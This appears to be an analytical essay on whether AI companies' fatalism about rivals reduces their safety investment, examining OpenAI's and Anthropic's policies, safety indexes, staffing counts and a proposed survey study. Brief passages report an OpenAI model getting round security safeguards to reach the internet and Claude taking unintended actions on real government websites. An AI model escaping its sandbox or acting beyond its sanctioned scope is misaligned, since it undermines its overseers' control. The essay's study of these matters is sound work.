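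A short section on "marginal risk" makes an exception if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened without such safeguards. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

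The section doesn't say who decides whether these conditions hold. Under OpenAI's usual procedure, an internal group of senior staff makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. No outsider has to agree with OpenAI about how careless the rival is. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause. In 2026, it wrote that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

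The clause applies the replacement argument to safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would stop 100 people from getting help with a weapon, but a rival's unguarded model would help 90 of them just as well. OpenAI's safeguards would then stop only the other ten, so removing them would do much less harm than before. OpenAI's leaders would still have to decide whether letting those ten people get help is a meaningful increase in risk.

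This reasoning is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself, because a second poorly guarded AI adds to the risk from the first. Yet the clause also covers AI that speeds up AI research, a capability that OpenAI says could threaten human control of the system. The condition about overall risk should keep OpenAI from lowering its safeguards in that case, if its leaders apply the condition strictly.

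Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. When the internal group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce this. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, which should include any decisive comparison with rivals, but it may summarise or redact what it publishes. The lack of any announcement is therefore only weak evidence that rivals' safeguards haven't influenced its own.

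Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute. One worry is that the least careful company could set the standard for everyone. If every company promised only to be slightly more careful than the worst, then whenever the worst lowered its standards, the others could lower theirs too. OpenAI says it will keep its standards above a careless rival's to avoid "a race to the bottom", but only its condition about overall risk sets a minimum.

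The company's beliefs about its rivals clearly shaped this rule, since it would have no purpose without those beliefs. There is no public evidence that the rule has changed a decision about any particular model.

Google DeepMind and Meta also take other developers into account. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. In its framework from the same month, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that test, a rival's release can lower the risk Meta assigns to its own model without anyone invoking an exception, because a capability available elsewhere is no longer unique.

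### What became of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't make its models safe enough in time, in wording quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Many people still understood the pledge as binding.

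On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The current version (2026) says that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

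Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. One company alone might also be unable to put in place some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that the strongest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

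The ambiguous tests and the impossible standard explain the change only when combined with Anthropic's belief about its rivals. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. If it couldn't meet a standard, the old pledge required it to pause. A pause seemed wrong only because Anthropic expected others to keep going. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

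A company that only wanted to protect its revenue might also have dropped the pledge and given the same explanation. But it would have had little reason to promise delays if its rivals became careful, as Anthropic did in an appendix. The promise supports Anthropic's explanation, but only weakly, because it may never require Anthropic to do anything. The belief about rivals probably did change this decision.

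No rival had yet forced Anthropic to change its policy, so it acted on a belief about what rivals would do. Anthropic writes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, requires proof that a rival has already acted. Anthropic defends the change by saying it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. Changing a promise in advance is more honest than breaking it once it becomes inconvenient, but it also means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept the original promise.

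In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the claim that competition made Anthropic weaken its commitments is oversimplified but not false. He reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. If rivals have drawn the same conclusion, they will trust Anthropic's new promises less.

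### What remains, and who decides

Whatever rivals do, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its protections against people who want to make chemical or biological weapons. These include filters that block dangerous requests and security controls on the model weights. The company must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a safety roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

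The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. But if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because rivals' systems already make the world dangerous, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must also set out how its safeguards compare with those of competitors, how much the comparison affected its judgment, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules make it harder to use the excuse that others will do it anyway, because more people have to accept it and Anthropic has to explain it in a published report.

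Three promises in the appendix depend on what competitors do. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. The table compares the promises with OpenAI's clause.

| | What the company must establish | What it then does | If it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: careless rival | A rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Keeps its safeguards |
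| Anthropic: clear lead | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | May delay, but has not promised to |
| Anthropic: careful rivals | All competitors with such models can make that strong argument | Matches or exceeds their safety, delaying if necessary | May delay, but has not promised to |
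| Anthropic: better safeguard elsewhere | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay | May copy it, but has not promised to |

The promise about a clear lead came closer to applying in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. If those models are imminent, the first half of the condition holds, but the second half, a clear lead, almost certainly doesn't. Amodei wrote later that month that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

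There is also no strong evidence that all of Anthropic's competitors can show that their most capable systems are safe, so neither promise to delay seems to apply. The promises don't cover a close race between companies that can't prove their systems are safe, which is the situation Anthropic feared when it dropped its pledge. The policy says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment.

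Anthropic also sets the threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it. On 8 July 2026 it revised the definition to exclude cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

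Anthropic complained of this ambiguity in February. It is a problem for any promise with a numerical trigger, and a bigger one when the company that made the promise also does the measuring. METR's review is some protection, because an outside organisation saw private data and published its disagreement, but METR could not delay anything.

### Inviting rivals to be careful, or excusing oneself for matching them

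A company that promises to be careful unless its rivals are careless has to stay careful until it has proof of their carelessness. A similar-sounding promise, to be careful if its rivals are careful, doesn't bind it until it has proof of their care. The difference matters when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI's clause is of the first kind, so it is stronger on this point, even though it reads more like an excuse. Two companies that start out careful and both have a clause like OpenAI's can stay careful indefinitely.

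If a rival releases a dangerous system without safeguards, OpenAI's clause allows OpenAI to relax its own. That makes the world more dangerous without giving the rival a new reason to improve. Even if the clause is meant as a threat to keep rivals careful, it is a weak one, because a company that has released such a system has shown that it isn't much troubled by the risk.

A company that invites rivals to join a safety promise has to offer them something in return for being careful, and specify what they must do in terms that both sides can check. Anthropic's promise about careful rivals partly does this, since a company that fears Anthropic will exploit any delay can learn from it that Anthropic would delay too. But the promise takes effect only if all competitors with highly capable models can show that the risk is contained, so one careless company releases Anthropic from it. If each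 competitor independently had an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them would meet it would be 64 per cent with two competitors but only 17 per cent with eight. A promise to match the careful companies step by step, even while one refused, would give each of them more reason to start.

A company can also go first and invite its rivals to follow. Anthropic has started waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one, a shorter version of the wait that Amodei wants the law to require. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment that may be extended. The short wait sets Anthropic back less than the full one would, and it shows rivals what Anthropic wants them to do.

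There is evidence that rivals do copy such steps. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, which contained the pledge to pause. Other pressures could have led them to do this, but OpenAI notes in a footnote to its framework that two of its internal reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy. Amodei also tries to spread good practices through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

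Mowshowitz likes this method but suspects that some candidates name a practice just to fit in. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a company has more influence on others' safety when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could set an example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic could delay longer than its strategy suggests, because it would lose only some of its influence by falling behind.

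### Shorter tests

OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder. The Financial Times reported that testers who once had months now sometimes had only days, and linked the change to competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. In 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

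In the framework, OpenAI similarly explains that it can now improve its models more often, so it wants automated tests that keep up with faster releases, along with occasional deeper investigations. This could be an improvement, since a computer can repeat in an afternoon what once took a team several weeks. But OpenAI says the deeper investigations include laboratory studies and work by outside experts, which are much harder to speed up.

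Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but says that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In a fast race, a company can therefore lose the chance to learn something important even if nobody decides to cut a test. Testing less often isn't always worse, however. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to test too often to be thorough.

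Competition probably influenced how much time OpenAI allowed for testing, because the pressure to release often comes largely from rivals' releases. But OpenAI did not cite a belief that others would go ahead, and a company with impatient customers and no close rival might also have hurried. These reports therefore don't show whether fatalism played any part. Records of internal discussions would show that it did if someone had argued that longer tests were pointless because a rival would release a similar model anyway.

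### Careful decisions in the same race

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants the time to improve the models' alignment and better protect their weights, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Constantin reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

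Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is nearly half the gap between the best open-weight model and the leaders a few days later, which was 93 days. He had no sign that rivals were slowing down, since Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its latest model's progress only the day before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

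Anthropic had reasons to delay besides caution. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe company. Anthropic may also have lost less by delaying than Amodei implied. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors were evidently not alarmed. Still, a company that believed restraint was useless while rivals carried on would not have delayed. The belief about rivals affected how Amodei described what Anthropic would lose, but it did not determine the decision.

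In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. OpenAI was responding to a specific failure, so its delay is weaker evidence of general caution than Anthropic's, which did not follow an incident. But OpenAI also delayed training without waiting for rivals to do the same.

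Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October, although it had even more reason to say that its restraint would change nothing. It was behind the leaders, and other capable models were already available. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

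That is a modest sacrifice, especially since most customers don't buy a model for its ability to attack computers. But Moonshot was about to publish the weights, after which it could no longer block dangerous requests or withdraw the model. The leaders of the deepfake project had faced a similar choice and rejected a filter because skilled people could remove it. Moonshot accepted a safeguard that only partly worked, and any belief that others would supply the same capability didn't stop it from doing so.

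In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. The suspension may make the tests less realistic, because a model can no longer use the live web as it would in ordinary work. But the decision depended little on what rivals did. No other company's actions could have stopped Claude from interfering with a website during Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic would have been responsible for any further incident.

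The belief that others will make the same advance can even make a company more careful. Nolan reports that in late November people in the industry were passing on rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they did not disclose their methods or name the algorithms.

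Anthropic and OpenAI had made such discoveries independently, so a third company could probably do so as well. Both kept their methods to themselves and moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards, to the first half of 2027, though someone looking for an excuse to publish could have said that the secret would come out anyway. Withholding the methods did little to set them back in the race, and may even have preserved an advantage over rivals. But if they expected others to find the same weaknesses, that was a reason to replace the vulnerable encryption sooner.

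## Whether fatalistic attitudes predict lower safety investment

A handful of company decisions isn't enough to establish whether fatalistic developers generally invest less in safety than others do. Researchers would need to measure both people's beliefs and what they or their companies put into safety, and to rule out other explanations for any link. No published study appears to do all three. Surveys of AI researchers have covered whether they think AGI is inevitable but not how they allocate time and staff, while people who track companies' safety work have little evidence of what anyone there believes beyond leaders' speeches.

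Fatalistic attitudes could help predict lower safety investment even if they don't cause it. If fatalistic talk reliably came before cuts to safety teams, a regulator could treat it as a warning sign. But a company that hoped to prevent the cuts by changing its employees' beliefs would need to know that those beliefs were the cause.

### An index of company safety practices

The broadest comparison of companies is the July 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. The institute gathered public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute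 averaged their grades.

Most of the index covers what companies publish, how their models score on safety benchmarks and who can overrule whom, rather than how much companies invest in safety. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor practice from poor transparency, and that it can't assess what companies spend on guarding their model weights because they rarely disclose it.

The ranking also changes quickly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the two latest editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI may have become less careful, but it had also stopped returning the questionnaire, and the experts could lower its score for that.

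A more awkward problem is that companies' grades in the index depend partly on their beliefs. One indicator covers whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another covers whether the company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Leaders who think no prohibition could work have little reason to endorse one, so that belief may lower their company's grade. The experts also criticised safety frameworks that make precautions depend on what rivals do. Belief in inevitability could therefore correlate with low grades even if it had no effect on safety work.

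### Counting staff, papers, computing power and weeks

The share of staff who work on safety is a more direct measure of safety investment. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that investment in safety roles looks like a "rounding error" beside what companies spend on making AI more powerful. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

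Mentat objects that the count leaves "safety" undefined. An engineer who spends half the week teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests could count as one safety worker, half of one or none. When the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety teams, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and that team works on the safety of current products.

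The share of a company's staff who work on safety can also fall because the company hires more people for other work. Epoch AI found that the share of open jobs in sales and related work rose within a year from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. If a company with 100 safety researchers among 2,000 staff hired 1,000 salespeople, its safety share would fall from 5 to 3.3 per cent. Comparing safety staff only with other technical staff would avoid this problem.

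Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looked at publications instead, using 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. An AI model classified them based on their titles. The share about safety rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic. Anthropic's decline fits poorly with its first place in the index, though a company can stay ahead while its lead shrinks.

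Readers pointed out that the count missed a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. They also noted that companies keep most of their work on more capable language models secret, which can make a company look safer than it is. If a company publishes 20 papers on safety and 40 on capabilities, its safety share is one-third. If it then withholds 30 of the capabilities papers, the share doubles to two-thirds without any change in the research. Finke acknowledged that the connection between the count and real effort was doubtful.

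Computing power would be a better measure in principle, because safety researchers compete directly with their colleagues for it. Outsiders would need companies' internal records to measure it, and someone would have to classify experiments that serve both safety and capabilities, such as training a model to follow instructions. Safety's share of computing power can also fall while the amount grows. If a company's computing power increases tenfold and safety's share drops from 5 to 2 per cent, safety researchers have four times as much as before. The share is a better guide than the amount to the company's priorities, but a worse guide to how much safety research it can do.

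Testing time is directly relevant to a release, but the public figures cover only outside testers. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before release. The two that answered both chose "more than two weeks" over the longer options, "more than three" and "more than five". The companies' own staff may have tested for longer.

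The number of weeks also doesn't show when the tests took place. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished only after many of its own staff were already using the model, too late to prevent harm from that internal use. Long tests can also reflect a worrying model rather than an unusually careful developer, so a fair comparison would have to involve models with similar capabilities. The most demanding tests can't be used to compare the companies, because none of the nine had run a controlled trial of how far the flagship model in the index could help people do harm.

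### Leaders' views beside their companies' grades

The table lists five companies' grades alongside views their leaders had expressed before the institute finished gathering evidence. The score is the average used to determine the grade, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

| Company | Grade and score | What its leaders had said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Amodei: stopping AI is "fundamentally untenable", and others would build it nearly as fast |
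| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Altman and colleagues: AI would be very hard to stop, but developers could agree to limit its pace |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Hassabis: would support a pause if other companies and countries joined |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Musk: AI is happening with or without him |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Its leaders play down the danger |

Amodei and Musk both said that others would go ahead without them, yet their companies ranked first and seventh. The gap may exist because Amodei thinks developers can still make AI safer, while Musk was partly reconciled to a bad outcome, but one can find a difference that fits between any two people. Mistral ranked last, and its leaders doubt the danger, which is a reason other than fatalism to spend little on safety.

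The views are also unstable. Legum (2026) reported in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that by September Musk was calling the danger "very significant" and telling people to believe the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI. Burke asked in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* what company leaders stood to gain from such warnings, which is a fair question about any statement in the table. The Future of Life Institute itself calls leaders' stated commitments an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

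A leader's views also don't necessarily represent the staff's. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI employees' political donations had shifted away from their leaders' and toward alignment with Anthropic's. If the people who run safety tests disagree with the chief executive, it isn't obvious whose beliefs should predict how long the tests last.

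Even with perfect measures of fatalism and safety investment, there would be too few AI companies to test reliably whether one predicts the other. Researchers usually accept a correlation as real only if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. The smaller the sample, the stronger the correlation has to be to meet that threshold.

| Sample | Weakest correlation that passes | True correlation that would pass four times in five |
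|---|---|---|
| 7 companies | 0.75 | About 0.9 |
| 9 companies | 0.67 | About 0.8 |
| 400 employees | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The row for seven companies would apply if the leaders of two of the nine had said too little to classify. Even a correlation as strong as the one between beliefs and choices in the mouse experiment (−0.54) would not be statistically significant with nine companies. The companies also differ in size, revenue and country, and adjusting for those three differences would raise the minimum correlation needed for significance from 0.67 to 0.81.

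A study of 400 employees could detect much weaker links, though these may be too weak to matter. At a correlation of 0.10, for example, differences in belief account for about 1 per cent of the differences in behaviour.

### What worried staff told Gladstone

In March 2024 the American company Gladstone AI published a report on AI and national security that the US State Department had commissioned. Its researchers spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*). One person worried that their company was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another thought their company couldn't contain an AGI, although it expected to build one fairly soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one company believed the company was gaming its safety tests.

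These accounts are testimony from people whose names and companies Gladstone withheld, and Perrigo doesn't say how many shared each concern. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, described the project as a clearing house for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, so contented employees had less reason to come forward. The report is good evidence that some people inside leading companies thought the hurry was harming safety, but it can't show how many did, or which companies were worse.

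It also gives little support to the idea that fatalism was the reason. Harris said many of these people hesitated to speak publicly because they expected to lose their influence over later decisions, which suggests they believed they had some. His co-author Edouard Harris mentioned another way to become careless, which people at the frontier had compared to Russian roulette. When a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, the next release seems safer than it is.

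### Other reasons for a link

Even if a survey found that fatalistic employees do less safety work, commercial pressure could be causing both the fatalism and the reduced safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share-sale filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build better AI, and that it won't slow down unilaterally. Staff at such a company may regularly hear that rivals won't wait, and may also get less time for tests.

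Fatalistic attitudes can predict lower safety investment without causing it. In a hypothetical company with 200 teams, half are under pressure from a rival's launch. The pressure makes these teams more likely to think caution is pointless and more likely to cut tests, but the belief itself has no effect on testing.

| | Teams that think caution is pointless | How many of them cut tests | Other teams | How many of them cut tests |
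|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival launch close | 60 | 36 (60%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| No rival launch | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All teams | 80 | 40 (50%) | 120 | 40 (33%) |

Comparing teams under the same pressure gives no sign that the belief makes them careless. If it did, believers would cut more tests than other teams facing the same launch. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and wrongly blame the belief.

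People may also skip safety work first and adopt fatalistic beliefs afterwards to excuse it. Asking about beliefs before the decision only partly solves this problem, because someone who expects to skip a test next month can adopt the excuse now.

Enthusiasm for AI is another possible explanation, as it is for the link between calling AGI inevitable and favouring speed. An optimist and a fatalist could both say that an extra month of tests would barely change the risk. The optimist might put the risk at 1 per cent without the tests and 0.5 per cent with them, while the fatalist might put it at 20 per cent either way. Researchers need to ask for the risk both with and without the tests, because they could mistake one group for the other if they asked only for the difference.

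Departures can also change the composition of the staff. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of one another in February. Coxon, who quit in September, had worked on training models, so worried people also leave other teams. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 staff are fatalistic and that 200 of the other 700 quit. The fatalistic share rises from 30 to 37.5 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. If the people who quit did much of the safety work, the company now has a larger share of fatalistic staff and does less safety work, but neither change caused the other.

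It is easy to overestimate how many people quit, because those who stay don't usually announce it. Coxon's resignation announcement drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

Believing that AI is inevitable can also lead people into safety work. Adler, for example, is an engineer who joined a safety team while expecting several companies to build AGI. If many others have done the same, people with this belief will be especially common on safety teams. If the same belief makes their colleagues invest less in safety, a survey that averaged everyone together might find no link between fatalism and safety investment.

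### A study that could settle more of it

An outside research group could survey about 400 employees at several frontier companies every six months for two years. More than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so 400 is realistic. The group should invite staff at random if companies will provide staff lists. Each participant would invent a code so that researchers could link their answers over time without knowing their name. The group would keep surveying people who quit and would not publish results for any subgroup of fewer than ten people.

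The survey would need a separate question for each of the five things people mean by "it's inevitable anyway".

| Meaning | Question |
|---|---|
| Someone will build it at some time | How likely is it that anyone will ever build AI that does every job better than people? |
| Someone will build it soon, whatever my company does | If your company stopped for a year, how much later would such AI arrive? |
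| My own part makes no difference | If you objected to the next release, how likely is it that the company would delay it? |
| It will turn out badly whatever anyone does | How likely is a catastrophe if the industry's safety effort stays the same, and if it doubles? |
| I have stopped trying | In the past six months, have you stopped pressing for a safety measure that you still want? |

People who answer yes to the last question should also say why, since someone who has not given up may still stay silent out of fear of a manager.

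Participants would then report what they had done since the previous survey, such as how often they had asked for more testing time and whether they had moved into or out of safety work. Managers would report how many weeks and people they had assigned to testing. Researchers could check these answers for whole teams, without identifying anyone, against release calendars and staffing records from companies willing to share them. The main comparison would be between colleagues at the same company, in similar jobs and under similar deadlines.

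A scenario experiment in the same survey would address cause more directly. Each participant would read about a model that is nearly ready for release and has given one strange test result. They would choose how many weeks to delay, and how many of 20 engineers to take off product work to investigate. The researchers would vary three details at random:

- A rival will release a similar model regardless, or will wait if this company waits.
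- A delay will cost the company a major customer, or it won't.
- The participant alone can approve the release, or any of five managers can.

The first detail changes what people believe about the rival, the second changes the commercial pressure, and the third makes the participant replaceable, as in the experiments with mice and donations. The scenario has to state the cost of delay separately, or participants will assume that a rival who goes ahead also takes their customers. About 50 people read each of the eight combinations, but every comparison uses all 400 because half of them see each version of a detail. If people's chosen delays typically differ from the average by about three weeks, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of six days.

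Participants might claim to be more careful than they are, since a hypothetical delay has no consequences for them. The later surveys offer a partial check, because if the scenarios are realistic, people who choose short delays in them should also ask for less testing time at work.

The experiment would count against the hypothesis if people chose almost the same delay whether or not the rival would wait, and whether or not other managers could approve the release. The result would have to be precise enough to rule out a difference of more than a few days, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. The repeated surveys would count against the hypothesis if people who thought their objections were useless later asked for as much testing as colleagues in the same position. If they asked for less, but had already done so before they came to think this, the belief would look more like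 an excuse for asking for less testing than the cause of it.
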